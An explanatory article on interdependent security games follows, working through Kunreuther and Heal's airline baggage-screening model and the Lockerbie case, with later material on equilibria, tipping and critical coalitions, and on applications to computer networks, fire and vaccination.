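# Interdependent security games: how one compromised node affects the security of connected systems

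## What interdependent security means and how it is modelled

An interdependent security game is a mathematical model in which several parties each decide how much to spend on protection, and the danger to each depends partly on what the others spend. The parties, called players, can be airlines, firms, households or individual computer users. The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal built the founding model in 2002 for airlines that screen baggage. Researchers have since applied the same idea to computer networks, infectious disease, fire safety and power grids.

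The case behind the airline model is Pan Am flight 103. A bomb destroyed the aircraft over Lockerbie, in Scotland, on 21 December 1988 and killed all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. In the High Court of Justiciary's *Her Majesty’s Advocate v Abdelbaset Ali Mohmed Al Megrahi*, the judgment from the trial of two Libyan suspects, three Scottish judges found that the suitcase holding the bomb left Malta on an Air Malta flight. At Frankfurt it changed to a Pan Am feeder flight, and at Heathrow it changed again, to flight 103. It travelled without a passenger. (The criminal case is still running: according to the Associated Press' *US judge eyes January trial date for Libyan man charged* (2026), a judge in Washington is aiming for January 2027 to try the man accused of making the bomb.)

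Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, describe the case as one of weak screening at the edge of a network. They say that the airline in Malta had minimal security procedures, and that nobody inspected the bag at Frankfurt or London because staff at each airport assumed it had been checked at the start of the journey.

The trial record is more complicated. The judges called the security system at Malta's Luqa airport "relatively elaborate". Soldiers ran every checked bag past an explosives sniffer, and the head loader counted the bags onto the aircraft. Prosecutors never showed how the suitcase got past these checks, which the judges called a "major difficulty for the Crown case". At Frankfurt, Pan Am x-rayed bags that arrived from other airlines, and the suitcase should have been among those x-rayed that day. But the operators were poorly trained, and Pan Am's management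 had told staff that the aircraft should leave with an x-rayed bag even if its owner had not boarded. At Heathrow, loaders put the New York bags from the Frankfurt flight into a container on the tarmac and drove it directly to the waiting aircraft.

So the claim that "nobody inspected it" is too strong, and lax screening in Malta is at best unproven. The case still fits the model, because a bag that another airline had accepted brought down a Pan Am aircraft, and no amount of care over the bags that Pan Am's own passengers checked in would have prevented it.

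Direct risk is the chance of a loss from a failure that begins at the player's own node, with probability $p$, as when a bomb gets through an airline's own check-in desk. Indirect risk is the chance of a loss from a failure that another player passes on, with probability $q$, as when the bomb arrives in a transferred bag. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, call this second route contamination. They find the same structure in a block of flats, where a fire can start in one's own kitchen or spread from a neighbour's, and in a computer network, where a hacker who controls one machine can reach the rest more easily. The players need not be close together, and Heal and Kunreuther cite the blackout of August 2003, which began in Ohio and did its worst damage hundreds of miles away.

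The two risks usually don't just add up. A second bomb on flight 103 would have done no further damage, or as Heal and Kunreuther put it, "you only die once". They handle this with a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If a failure costs $L$ whichever way it comes, an unprotected player's expected loss is

$$L\,[\,p + (1-\alpha p)\,q\,].$$

When $\alpha = 0$, the player can suffer both losses in full, and when $\alpha = 1$, the indirect loss counts only if the direct loss has not happened. If $p = q = 0.1$, the expected loss is $0.20L$ with $\alpha = 0$ and $0.19L$ with $\alpha = 1$. This gap grows with the probabilities. Nearly all the literature assumes $\alpha = 1$.

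### The definition and the cost function

*A Survey of Interdependent Information Security Games*, a 2014 review by Laszka, Felegyhazi and Buttyan, gives the most systematic definition of interdependent security games. A model qualifies if it has several "selfish but non-malicious" players who choose whether, or how much, to invest in security. Each player wants to keep its own risk and spending low, and its risk depends on the investments of some or all of the others.

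A game between one attacker and one defender falls outside this definition, even if each reacts to the other, because there is no second defender whose choices could affect the first one's risk. The definition also excludes a group of defenders whose risks are independent. If two firms run the same flawed software, one attack can hit both and their losses will tend to come together, but their security is interdependent in this sense only if one firm's spending changes the other's risk.

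Player $i$ then chooses its investment $x_i$ to minimise

$$L_i f_i(x) + C_i x_i .$$

- $x_i$ is how much player $i$ invests. In many models it is a yes-or-no choice, 1 for buying the protection and 0 for going without, as with antivirus software. In others it can take any value from zero up, as with the sensitivity of an intrusion alarm, where a higher setting means more warnings for staff to work through.
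- $x$ without a subscript is the list of everyone's investments, from player 1 to player $n$.
- $f_i(x)$ is player $i$'s risk given that whole list, usually the probability that it suffers an incident. Both direct and indirect risk go into it.
- $L_i$ is what player $i$ loses if the incident happens.
- $C_i$ is the price of one unit of investment. Where the choice is yes or no, this is simply the cost of protection, $c$.

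The first term is therefore the expected loss and the second is the security bill. Everything specific to a given model sits in $f_i$. If $f_i$ depended on $x_i$ alone, this would be an ordinary budgeting problem, with each player weighing its own bill against its own losses. (The survey describes $f_i$ as "non-decreasing" in $x_i$. That must be a slip for non-increasing, since the point of investing is to lower the risk.)

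The basic version also assumes that players know the whole situation, calculate correctly and are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average cost. Laszka and colleagues list models that relax each of these assumptions, with players who dislike risk, who know only the probabilities of what their neighbours face, or who care somewhat about their friends' losses. They call strict rationality and pure selfishness "very rough simplifications", which seems fair. These simplifications are useful as a baseline, because if even well-informed players who calculate correctly invest too little in protection, ignorance can't be the explanation.

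### Terms from game theory

We can define most of the terms using a hypothetical block of ten flats. Suppose a sprinkler costs its owner 100 a year. By stopping fires that start in the owner's flat, it saves the owner 80 a year in expected damage and the nine neighbours a combined 70. We ignore for now the small chance that one flat would have burned twice.

The neighbours' 70 is an externality, an effect of one player's choice on others that the player does not pay or get paid for. It is positive here, but externalities can also be negative, as when a visible burglar alarm leads a burglar to target the house next door.

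A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. In this block, it is a Nash equilibrium for no owner to fit a sprinkler, because an owner who fitted one alone would pay 100 to save 80. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome or the only equilibrium possible. Some games have several, and in some of those games a change by a few players makes it worthwhile for all the rest to follow, which economists call tipping.

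The social optimum is the set of choices that minimises the players' total cost. Each sprinkler costs 100 and prevents 150 of damage across the building, so the optimum is a sprinkler in every flat. Laszka and colleagues record the objection that a social optimum need not be fair. If one flat had a restaurant kitchen and the nine above it were households, the cheapest arrangement for the building might make the restaurant pay the whole bill.

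The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the total cost at the social optimum. Ten flats without sprinklers lose 1,500 a year to fire. With sprinklers, they pay 1,000 and, on these assumptions, lose nothing, so the price of anarchy is 1.5. A value of 1 would mean that selfish choices add no cost, and any excess over 1 represents the most a regulator could gain by changing behaviour.

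Free-riding is spending less on protection because others' spending already lowers one's risk. For example, parents who know that nearly every other child in the school is vaccinated may not vaccinate their own, because that child is unlikely to be exposed to the disease.

Under-protection can occur without free-riding. The owners in the block of flats hold back from installing sprinklers because much of the benefit would go to other people. They are not free-riding, since nobody has a sprinkler and there is no spending by others to benefit from. A separate question is how others' investment affects a player's own reason to invest. Choices are strategic substitutes if others' investment makes one's own less worthwhile, and strategic complements if it makes one's own more worthwhile.

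Vaccination is an example of substitutes. The more people take the vaccine, the rarer the disease becomes and the less benefit the next dose provides. Heal and Kunreuther give research spending as another example, since a firm that can learn from a rival's discoveries has less reason to pay for its own research.

Sprinklers are complements once the model includes the chance that a flat could catch fire both from inside and from next door. A sprinkler that stops only fires that start in the owner's flat saves nothing in a year when a neighbour's fire would have burned the flat anyway. As more neighbours fit sprinklers, fewer fires spread from next door, so the owner's own sprinkler prevents more losses. Vaccination also benefits others, but each new vaccination reduces the next person's incentive to get vaccinated. Knowing that an investment has a positive externality therefore isn't enough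 to tell whether it will encourage others to invest.

### Four choices that separate the models

Models that share this cost function can still give very different results, mostly because they define $f_i$ differently. The most important choices are how risk passes from one player to another, how far it travels, whether the attacker reacts to the defences, and whether protection is complete.

Some models of interdependent security trace how a failure spreads from one player to another. For example, a computer worm sent by email reaches the recipient because the sender's machine is infected, and the sender's spending on antivirus software matters only because it affects how likely that infection is. Epidemic models work this way, with players who move between states such as susceptible and infected. Other models leave out the mechanism and compute risk directly from the players' investments.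 For instance, the lowest investment, the highest investment or the sum of all investments may set a common level of security for everyone. These models are much easier to solve, but in the version based on total effort, every player influences every other equally. Laszka and colleagues regard that as a severe limit because real firms deal with some partners and not others. An intermediate approach gives each pair of players its own weight, so that a supplier's spending can count for more than a stranger's.

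A model can let a failure travel one link, a fixed number of links, or as far as the unprotected part of the network reaches. Kunreuther and Heal let a bag change airlines only once. This fits Pan Am flight 103, where the suitcase changed aircraft twice but changed airlines only at Frankfurt, since the transfer at Heathrow was between two Pan Am aircraft. One link is therefore enough to describe the case if the players are airlines, but two are needed if they are airports. The right distance depends on who decides on protection, so the modeller has to settle that before drawing the network.

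Most of the models treat the threat as a fixed background hazard, so $p$ stays the same whatever security measures anyone installs. That is reasonable for kitchen fires but much less so for bombs, which makes it a little odd that the founding example is a terrorist attack. The High Court of Justiciary judges found it hard to believe that someone sending a bomb through the transfer system would have relied on a chance miscount of bags. An attacker who plans will look for the weak point, so one player's investment can raise the danger to another.

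How a security measure affects others also depends on whether attackers can see it. Kunreuther and Heal mention work by Ayres and Levitt on a car-tracking device that thieves cannot detect. The device benefited the public far more than the buyer, whereas a visible alarm may only move the theft to another car.

In Heal and Kunreuther's classification, whether investments are complements or substitutes depends on whether protection is complete. In their airline model, an airline that invests eliminates its direct risk but remains exposed to transferred bags, which they assume it has no time to check. Protection is therefore partial, and investments are complements. Investments are substitutes when protection is complete, meaning that a player who invests can neither suffer from others' failures nor pass on its own. A perfect vaccine provides complete protection, as did El Al's practice of inspecting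 transferred bags as well as its own.

Some models make the weaker assumption that investing lowers a player's risks but doesn't eliminate any of them, even the direct one. The sniffer at Luqa provided this kind of protection, since it could detect many explosives but would not normally have detected Semtex.

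## The basic game: investing when others can pass their failures on

Kunreuther and Heal's basic game has two identical airlines, and each decides whether to screen the bags that its own passengers check in. They choose simultaneously and without communicating, and both know all the costs and probabilities. Screening costs $c$ per trip and removes the airline's direct risk, but not the risk from transferred bags. According to *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012), which extends the model to deliberate attacks, the volume of traffic makes it impractical to screen transferred bags.

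On any trip, an airline that doesn't screen has a probability $p$ of loading a bomb that explodes on its own aircraft, and a probability $q$ of loading one that explodes on the other airline's aircraft. An airline that suffers an explosion loses $L$. The table gives the expected cost to airline 1, with figures in brackets for Heal and Kunreuther's example, where $p = 0.1$, $q = 0.2$, $L = 1000$ and $c = 95$.

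| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 screens | $c$ (95) | $c + qL$ (295) |
| Airline 1 does not screen | $pL$ (100) | $pL + (1-p)qL$ (280) |

If both airlines screen, each pays for screening and no bomb gets through. If only airline 1 screens, it pays for screening and still has an expected loss of $qL$ from airline 2's bags. If only airline 2 screens, airline 1 pays nothing for screening and has only the expected loss from its own bags, $pL$.

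When neither airline screens, airline 1 can lose its aircraft to a bomb in its own bags or in a bag from airline 2. The expected loss from its own bags is $pL$, as before. A bomb from airline 2 adds to the loss only if airline 1's own bags haven't already destroyed the aircraft, which has probability $1-p$. The expected loss added by airline 2's bags is therefore $(1-p)qL$, or 180 instead of 200. This is the case $\alpha = 1$ from the previous section, and it assumes that the two failures are independent.

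Here $q$ is the unconditional probability that a failure arrives from the other player. In the journal version, Heal and Kunreuther define it as the probability of the whole sequence, in which one airline loads a dangerous bag, transfers it, and the bag explodes on the other airline. That definition matches the table. The 2002 working paper is less clear, because it describes $q$ as the probability that a dangerous bag is transferred "once accepted for carriage by one airline", which sounds like a conditional probability. On that reading, a bomb would reach airline 1 from airline 2 with probability $pq = 0.02$, and the table would be wrong.

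### What the price of protection decides

If airline 2 screens, airline 1 should screen whenever $c < pL$, which is 100 in the example. If airline 2 doesn't, airline 1 should screen only if $c + qL < pL + (1-p)qL$, which simplifies to

$$c < pL(1-q) = 80 .$$

The missing 20 comes from trips on which bombs would arrive by both routes, which happens with probability $pq = 0.02$. Screening doesn't save the aircraft on these trips, because airline 1 stops the bomb on its own route but not the other one.

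There are four ranges of $c$:

- Below 80, each airline screens whatever the other does.
- From 80 to 100, each airline wants to screen only if the other does. Both screening is an equilibrium, and so is neither screening. At $c = 95$, an airline should screen only if it thinks there is at least a 75% chance that the other will.
- From 100 to 280, neither airline gains by screening, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium has no screening. Yet each would then pay 280, when both could have paid $c$.
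- Above 280, screening costs more than the losses it prevents, and both airlines are better off taking the risk.

(Both versions of the paper once print the second range with its ends reversed.)

The third range is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating and all end up worse off for it. Heal and Kunreuther distinguish it from the second range, which is a coordination problem. At $c = 95$, airline 1 only has to convince airline 2 that it will screen, since airline 2 will then want to screen too. At $c = 150$, an airline saves 50 by not screening even if it is sure the other will screen, so cooperation needs something from outside the game, such as a fine.

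The price of anarchy is 1 when protection costs less than 80. Just above 80 it jumps to 3.5, because the worst equilibrium costs each airline 280 and the best outcome costs each 80. It then falls steadily as protection gets more expensive, reaching 1 again at 280. So the waste relative to the optimum is greatest when protection is fairly cheap.

The second range, which has two equilibria, exists only because of the factor $1-p$. If losses added up, introducing screening would save an airline exactly $pL$, whatever the other airline did. Both thresholds would then be 100, and no range would have two equilibria. Each airline would still endanger the other, and there would still be a prisoner's dilemma for screening costs from 100 to 300.

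The second range, where there are two equilibria, has width $pqL$, and the third, where the game is a prisoner's dilemma, has width $(1-p)qL$. Their ratio is $p/(1-p)$, or one to nine in the example. If $p$ were one in a million, the second range would be about a millionth as wide as the third. Heal and Kunreuther claim in the abstract of their journal article that there are two equilibria "for a wide range of cost and risk parameters". But for two airlines and realistic probabilities of a bomb on any one trip, the range is tiny, and the game is almost purely a prisoner's dilemma. Two equilibria become a serious possibility when failures are common or when many players can pass them on.

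### More than two players

Identical players still all make the same choice in equilibrium if none of them chooses at random. Suppose nine airlines screen and a tenth doesn't. Each of the nine finds screening worthwhile despite the danger from the tenth. The tenth faces no danger from the others, so screening would save it even more, and it should screen too.

A player will pay at most $pL$ for protection if everyone else has it, regardless of the number of players. If nobody else has it, the most a player will pay depends on how many others a single failure can harm.

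A bomb can destroy only one aircraft. Heal and Kunreuther assume that a transferred bag is equally likely to go to any of the other $n-1$ airlines, so the chance that one particular unscreened airline harms another particular airline is $q/(n-1)$. An airline that screens alone has to escape this danger $n-1$ times over, and its threshold is

$$pL\left(1-\frac{q}{n-1}\right)^{n-1}.$$

With three airlines the threshold is $100 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 81$. With ten it is about 81.7, and it never exceeds $pLe^{-q}$, about 81.9. It barely changes because each new airline is one more possible source of a bomb but also one more possible destination. It rises slightly because, with more sources, two bombs are more likely to reach the same aircraft, where the second does no further damage.

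(The working paper gives the expected loss from the other nine airlines as 18.4. The correct figure is about 183, and the misprint seems to be this loss multiplied by $p$. The threshold of 81.6 printed beside it is nearly right.)

A computer virus, on the other hand, can infect one machine and go on to infect every other. Kunreuther and Heal call it a public bad, meaning that harm to one victim doesn't reduce its capacity to harm the next, and they call the bomb a private bad. In their network version, an owner can protect a computer against attacks from outside but not against a virus from the internal network, which is supposed to be a "friendly" source. Each unprotected machine now reaches any given other machine with the full probability $q$, and the threshold for a lone investor is

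$$pL(1-q)^{n-1}.$$

With the same numbers, the two versions compare as follows.

| Number of players | Airlines: threshold for a lone investor | Airlines: cost to each if nobody invests | Computers: threshold for a lone investor | Computers: cost to each if nobody invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.0 | 280 | 80.0 | 280 |
| 3 | 81.0 | 271 | 64.0 | 424 |
| 10 | 81.7 | 265 | 13.4 | 879 |
| 20 | 81.8 | 264 | 1.4 | 987 |
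| No limit | 81.9 | 263 | 0 | 1,000 |

Suppose protection costs 50. Ten airlines will all buy it, because it is worth at least 81.7 to each of them whatever the others do. Ten computer owners may all buy it or all go without, because an owner who expects no one else to invest will pay at most 13.4. If none of them invests, each bears a cost of 879 instead of 50, so the price of anarchy is nearly 18. The airlines would not need a regulator in this case, but the computer owners could be stuck in the equilibrium where no one invests, even though they would all be better off if everyone did.

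Even in the airline version, the incentive to invest can weaken considerably if transfers are very likely. As $q$ approaches 1 in a large industry, a lone investor's threshold falls to about 37% of $pL$. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) puts the remaining benefit at 63%, but that is the share contagion removes. In the computer version, by contrast, the threshold approaches zero as the network grows.

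The working paper overstates this last result. It says that if one compromised player can contaminate all the others, investment "can never be a dominant strategy if its cost is positive", meaning that the others can always act in a way that makes it not worth buying. This is true only in the limit as the number of players grows. With ten computers, protection that costs 10 is worth buying whatever the others do.

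The limit also requires $q$ to stay at 0.2 as the network grows, so that the millionth machine is as dangerous to each of the others as the second was. In most real systems a player is in direct contact with only a few others. For fires, Kunreuther and Heal replace $n-1$ with $m$, the number of flats from which a fire could spread to a given one. The insurance agent for the building where Heal lived told him that a serious fire usually destroys the floor where it starts, while smoke and flames damage the two floors above and water damages the two below. If fire could spread to a flat from four others, the threshold would be $100 \times 0.8^4$, about 41, in a building of any height.

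Another problem with using these numbers for computers is that a machine has to be infected before it can infect others, so $q$ cannot be larger than $p$, as Heal and Kunreuther note. This limit does not apply to bombs, because a bag that explodes on another airline's aircraft has not harmed the first airline. The journal version has a second example, with $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.1$, that respects the limit. In that example, the threshold for one of ten computer owners is about 77 if none of the others invest and 200 if they all do. The drop is proportionally much smaller than the one from 100 to 13.4, but the threshold for investing alone still goes to zero as $n$ grows.

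Bankruptcy works the same way as the computer version. Heal and Kunreuther give the example of Barings, a British merchant bank destroyed by a single trader in its Singapore branch. The bank's other divisions failed too, however carefully they had managed their own risks. A division that expects the others to gamble therefore has less reason to be careful, and in a firm with many divisions it may have almost none.

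### How well the assumptions hold

Real airlines are not identical. In *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, Kearns and Ortiz estimated how bags move between 122 carriers from 35,362 reservations made on 26 August 2002, using passengers who changed airlines as a proxy for their bags. The transfers were very uneven. Kearns and Ortiz then simulated carriers that gradually adjusted their investment towards whatever cost them less. The 13 busiest ended up not investing, all those ranked 34th or lower invested fully, and results were mixed for those in between. The large carriers did not invest because so many of their bags came from other airlines.

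So when players differ, some can invest while others don't, and persuading a few large ones may be enough to get the rest to invest. But only the pattern of transfers in this study came from data. Kearns and Ortiz chose a direct risk of 1% and a screening cost of 0.9% of the loss for illustration. With those values, a carrier should invest only if its indirect risk is below 10%. They admit that a 1% risk is "(hopefully)" unrealistic, but argue that the relationship between the parameters matters, not their absolute size. Absolute size does seem to matter, though, because if every probability and the cost of screening were a thousand times smaller, no carrier's indirect risk could exceed 0.1%, and all 122 would invest.

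The assumption that investing removes all of the investor's direct risk matters more than it seems to. Kearns and Ortiz say that relaxing it has "no qualitative effect on the model", which is right if the only change is that the investor keeps some direct risk. If screening removed 80% of direct risk, both thresholds in the two-airline example would fall by a fifth, to 80 and 64, and the four ranges would remain.

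Imperfect protection can also let through failures that harm others, and in a large network this changes the result. Suppose that protection cuts $p$ from 0.1 to 0.02 and $q$ from 0.2 to 0.04. In a network of ten computers where the other nine are protected, protection is worth about 55 to the tenth owner. In a network of a hundred where the other 99 are protected, it is worth only 1.4, because at least one of them is almost certain to infect the last computer anyway. If protection costs more than that, the equilibrium in which everyone invests no longer exists, whereas under perfect protection it existed but owners might settle in a worse one.

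Assuming that a failure travels only one link is reasonable for a bag that changes airlines once, but much harder to defend for a virus. In the network version, a protected computer can catch a virus from an unprotected one but never passes it on, though there is no obvious reason why it couldn't. The journal's numbers imply that an infected machine infects any given other machine half the time. If one of three computers is unprotected, each of the others faces a 10% risk in the basic model. If protected machines could pass the virus on just as easily, the risk would be 12.5%. Longer chains add more risk, and accounting for them requires a model that follows a failure across the whole network.

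Kunreuther and Heal also hold $p$ and $q$ fixed, though they note that terrorists may respond to security measures. In *You Only Die Once*, they let the danger to unprotected airlines rise as more of the others invest. Fewer airlines are then unprotected, but each is more dangerous, so they say the net effect on the risk from transferred bags is unclear in advance. They then assume that the total risk passed on falls, and conclude that airlines will be more willing to invest than under a fixed threat.

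That assumption can fail badly. Suppose that when only one of the two airlines screens, attackers send every bomb they would have put through its desks through the other airline instead. For the airline that doesn't screen, $p$ doubles to 0.2 and $q$ doubles to 0.4. The airline that screens now faces an expected loss of 400 from transferred bags, compared with 280 if neither had screened, so neither airline would want to screen first, even if screening were free. Once one airline screens, though, screening is worth 200 to the other instead of 100, so the other would want to follow if screening cost less than 200.

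## Two equilibria, and how a few players can move the rest

In the basic game the players are identical, so in equilibrium either all of them invest or none does. In Heal and Kunreuther's general model, each player has its own cost, loss and risks, so we can work out which few players can get the rest to invest.

The model reduces each player's decision to a threshold, the highest price it would pay for protection. Let $K$ be the set of players who invest. Failures from players outside $K$ reach player $i$ with probability $q_i^N(K)$ if it has no protection and $q_i^S(K)$ if it has. Its expected loss is $L_i[p_i + (1-\alpha p_i)\,q_i^N(K)]$ without protection, and its expected cost is $c_i + L_i\,q_i^S(K)$ with it. The two are equal when protection costs

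$$c_i(K) = L_i\,[\,p_i + (1-\alpha p_i)\,q_i^N(K) - q_i^S(K)\,],$$

and the player invests if its actual cost $c_i$ is lower than this. As before, $\alpha$ is 1 if a second failure does no further damage and 0 if losses add up in full.

In the airline game, screening does not cover transferred bags, so $q_i^N$ and $q_i^S$ are equal and the threshold simplifies to $p_iL_i\,[1-\alpha q_i(K)]$. As more players invest, $q_i(K)$ falls and the threshold rises.

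Suppose three airlines each have $L = 1000$, $p = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$. Player 1 is large and passes a failure to each of the others with probability 0.3. Players 2 and 3 are small and each do so with probability 0.05. If nobody invests, player 1 receives no failure from the other two with probability $0.95 \times 0.95$, so its threshold is 90.25. For players 2 and 3, that probability is $0.7 \times 0.95$, so their thresholds are each 66.5.

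| | Cost of protection | Threshold if no other player invests | Threshold if only player 1 invests | Threshold if both others invest | Expected loss if nobody invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 92 | 90.25 | – | 100 | 187.75 |
| Player 2 | 80 | 66.5 | 95 | 100 | 401.5 |
| Player 3 | 80 | 66.5 | 95 | 100 | 401.5 |

### Why only partial protection allows tipping

Heal and Kunreuther sort these games into three classes: partial protection, complete protection and positive externalities. The airline game belongs to the partial protection class. This is the only class where choices are complements, so it is the only one where investment by some players can lead others to invest.

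With complete protection, $q_i^S$ is zero and the threshold is $L_i\,[p_i + (1-p_i)\,q_i(K)]$, which falls as others invest. Vaccination is one example. Another is a division that splits off from its parent company, so that it and the other divisions can no longer harm each other.

With the numbers from the two-airline game, $p = 0.1$, $q = 0.2$ and $L = 1000$, a vaccine is worth 280 to a person whose only contact is unvaccinated and 100 to one whose contact is vaccinated. At a price of 150, one person gets vaccinated and the other doesn't. Either person could be the one who does, so Heal and Kunreuther's payoff table has two equilibria here, although they say that games of this class have only one. "Both vaccinated" and "neither vaccinated" can't be equilibria at the same price, because the former needs a price of at most 100 and the latter a price of at least 280.

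(They also say that vaccinating the second person would lower the total cost in this case. It would raise it, from 250 to 300. Their sum charges the unvaccinated person for catching the disease from the vaccinated one, which the model rules out. With two people, too few get vaccinated only at prices from 280 to 460, where neither buys the vaccine although one dose would save more than it costs.)

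Positive externalities arise when an investment produces something others can use, such as research. Suppose a research project succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 100 to each of two firms, whichever one makes the discovery. The project is worth 50 to a firm whose rival does no research, but only 25 to one whose rival does. If it costs 30, only one firm will invest. Together the firms would make 90 if both invested, compared with 70 when only one does, but the second firm would have to pay 30 for a project worth 25 to it.

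In both of these classes, persuading one player to invest lowers everyone else's threshold, and may cause another player to stop.

Airlines could easily fall outside the partial protection class. Suppose that screening also stops a share $b$ of the failures that other players pass on. The threshold becomes $L\,[p + (b-p)\,q]$, so choices are complements only if $b$ is smaller than $p$. If $p = 0.1$, equipment that caught one transferred bomb in five would turn complements into substitutes, and tipping would no longer be possible. If $p$ were one in a million, almost any check on incoming bags would have the same effect. *Computing Nash Equilibria in Generalized Interdependent Security Games*, by Chan and Ortiz, allows protection to block transferred risk and studies games with complements, with substitutes and with both.

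Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, explains this by distinguishing how much others' investment benefits protected players from how much it benefits unprotected players. Both groups gain, but if unprotected players gain more, each new investor reduces the incentive for others to invest. He also shows that when investment encourages more investment, the usual result is a coordination problem, and the bad equilibrium can have a very high price of anarchy.

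### Finding the equilibria

To prove that an equilibrium exists, Heal and Kunreuther give a procedure for finding one:

1. Start with every player investing.
2. Let every player who would be better off without protection stop.
3. Check the remaining investors again, since their thresholds may have fallen, and repeat until nobody else wants to stop.

With complements, a player who stops never wants to start again, because later departures only lower its threshold. The procedure therefore ends after at most $n$ rounds. In the three-player example nobody stops, since each threshold is 100 and the costs are 92, 80 and 80. If player 1's cost were 110 instead, it would stop in the first round. The thresholds of players 2 and 3 would then fall to 70, below their costs of 80, so they would stop in the second round and nobody would be left investing.

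The procedure also finds the equilibrium with the most investment. A player that drops out in the first round wouldn't invest even if everyone else did, so it doesn't invest in any equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to each later round. Starting with nobody investing and letting players join gives the equilibrium with the least investment. If both runs reach the same equilibrium, it is the only one in which no player chooses at random.

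Heal and Kunreuther present the proof as covering all three classes, but it works only when players' investments are complements. If both people in the earlier example started out vaccinated at a vaccine price of 150, both would prefer to stop, and once they had stopped, both would want the vaccine again.

All investing and none investing are both equilibria when every player's cost lies between its threshold if nobody else invests and its threshold if everyone else does. Every player is then better off if all invest, because each pays less than $p_iL_i$ for protection and faces no other risk. If nobody invests, each loses at least $p_iL_i$ from its own failures alone. All three players in the example meet this condition, and they pay 252 in total if they all invest and lose about 991 if none does.

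There can also be equilibria in which only some players invest. Suppose 20 players form ten pairs, and the members of each pair endanger only each other. Each pair can settle on investing or not investing regardless of the others, which makes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equilibria. Dhall, Lakshmivarahan and Verma (2009) analyse how many equilibria such games can have in *On the Number and the Distribution of the Nash Equilibria*. According to *On the Complexity of Tipping in Super-Modular Games* (Cremeans, 2014), they found that a game with $n$ players can have as many as $2^{n/2}$ equilibria, even when each player's investment encourages all the others to invest.

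### Tipping the bad equilibrium

Suppose none of the three players invests, and a regulator or trade association offers player 1 a subsidy of 2. This lowers player 1's cost of protection from 92 to 90, below its threshold of 90.25, so it invests. Its investment raises the thresholds of players 2 and 3 from 66.5 to 95, above their cost of 80, so they invest too. Once both are protected, player 1's threshold rises to 100. It will now pay the full 92, so the subsidy can end.

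Player 1 needs the subsidy only because it expects the others to stay as they are. If it knew that they would follow, it would compare 92 with its present loss of 187.75 and invest at its own expense. Cremeans points out that, in general, players who could foresee a cascade would go directly to its end. A promise to pay player 1 the subsidy only if the others failed to follow would work equally well, and would cost nothing if they did. Laboratory experiments can test how pessimistic people are in this position.

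Heal and Kunreuther call a set of players a critical coalition if every other player wants to invest once all members of the set invest. In the example, player 1 is a critical coalition on its own. Players 2 and 3 together form another, but persuading them would take subsidies of 13.5 each.

Like the two equilibria in the basic game, a critical coalition that works through incentives alone requires $\alpha$ to be above zero.

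Heal and Kunreuther find the smallest critical coalition by ranking players by how much each one's investment reduces the others' expected losses, then taking players from the top until the rest want to invest. The players to persuade are therefore those who pose the greatest risk to others, and they may not be the ones with the most to lose. In the example, player 1 ranks first, although it has the smallest expected loss of the three.

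They then argue that the smallest critical coalition is also the cheapest to persuade. Leaving out an unnecessary member would save a subsidy, so the cheapest coalition has no unnecessary members. This is true, but a coalition with no unnecessary members is not necessarily the smallest.

A different set of three players shows that both results can fail. Suppose players A and B each pass failures to every other player with probability 0.1, and player C does so with probability 0.05. Investing costs them 86, 86 and 95 respectively, and $p$ and $L$ are as before. With nobody investing, their thresholds are 85.5, 85.5 and 81. If C alone invests, A and B follow at once, because their thresholds rise to 90. If A alone invests, C's threshold also rises to 90, but this is still below C's cost of 95. The smallest critical coalition is therefore C, the least dangerous player, and persuading it costs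 14. Persuading A and B costs only 1 in total, and C then follows.

The ranking rule can fail when one player is much harder to persuade than the rest, because including that player in the coalition may reduce the number needed to tip the group. Both results hold if every player's cost exceeds its threshold by the same amount. The cost of a coalition then depends only on its size, and the most dangerous players have the most influence on the others. But in the abstract of *Modeling interdependent risks* (2007), the journal version of the general model, Heal and Kunreuther still claim that the smallest coalition is the cheapest.

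### Cascades and reversals

A cascade is a form of tipping in which the other players follow one after another. In Heal and Kunreuther's example, a large airline passes failures to two smaller ones. When the large airline starts screening, the smaller airlines' cost thresholds rise from 63 to 90. If screening costs one of them 85 and the other 95, only the first follows immediately. This raises the second airline's threshold to 100, so it then follows too.

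*Social Reinforcement* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) defines a tipping set broadly enough to include cascades. A set of players qualifies if, once its members are committed to investing, the only equilibrium left is the one in which everyone invests. Player 2 in the original example can therefore also tip the others. Its investment raises player 1's threshold to 95, so player 1 invests, and then player 3 does too. Tipping the others through player 2 costs 13.5 instead of 1.75, so the cost can vary a lot even among sets of one player. Player A can likewise tip B and then C, at a cost of 0.5.

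The same player may also be able to reverse the result. Suppose all three players in the original example are investing and player 1's cost rises from 92 to just over 100. Player 1 stops investing, which lowers the thresholds of players 2 and 3 to 70, so they stop too. If player 2's cost rose above 100 instead, only player 2 would stop. A subsidy that has ended may therefore have to resume if player 1's circumstances change.

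The number of players needed to tip the rest depends on how concentrated the danger is. In the previous section's game with ten identical airlines and a screening cost of 95, seven must invest before the other three want to. With a hundred airlines, 74 must invest first, about the same share, because each airline poses less danger as the industry grows. With identical computers and a protection cost of 50, six out of ten or 96 out of a hundred must invest first, because no owner will invest if more than three others are unprotected.

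Heal and Kunreuther prove that a game with enough players always has a tipping set that leaves at least two players to follow, provided each new investor increases everyone else's incentive to invest by some minimum amount. In the airline game, that increase shrinks towards zero as the industry grows, so adding airlines doesn't make tipping any easier.

### Computing the answer for a real network

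Kearns and Ortiz show that finding one equilibrium is easy even with many players who all differ, though finding all of them can be difficult. Their algorithm first checks whether everyone investing or nobody investing is an equilibrium. If neither is, at least one player has a choice that is best whatever the others do. The algorithm fixes that player's choice, looks for others whose choice is now settled, and repeats. The number of steps grows at most with the square of the number of players.

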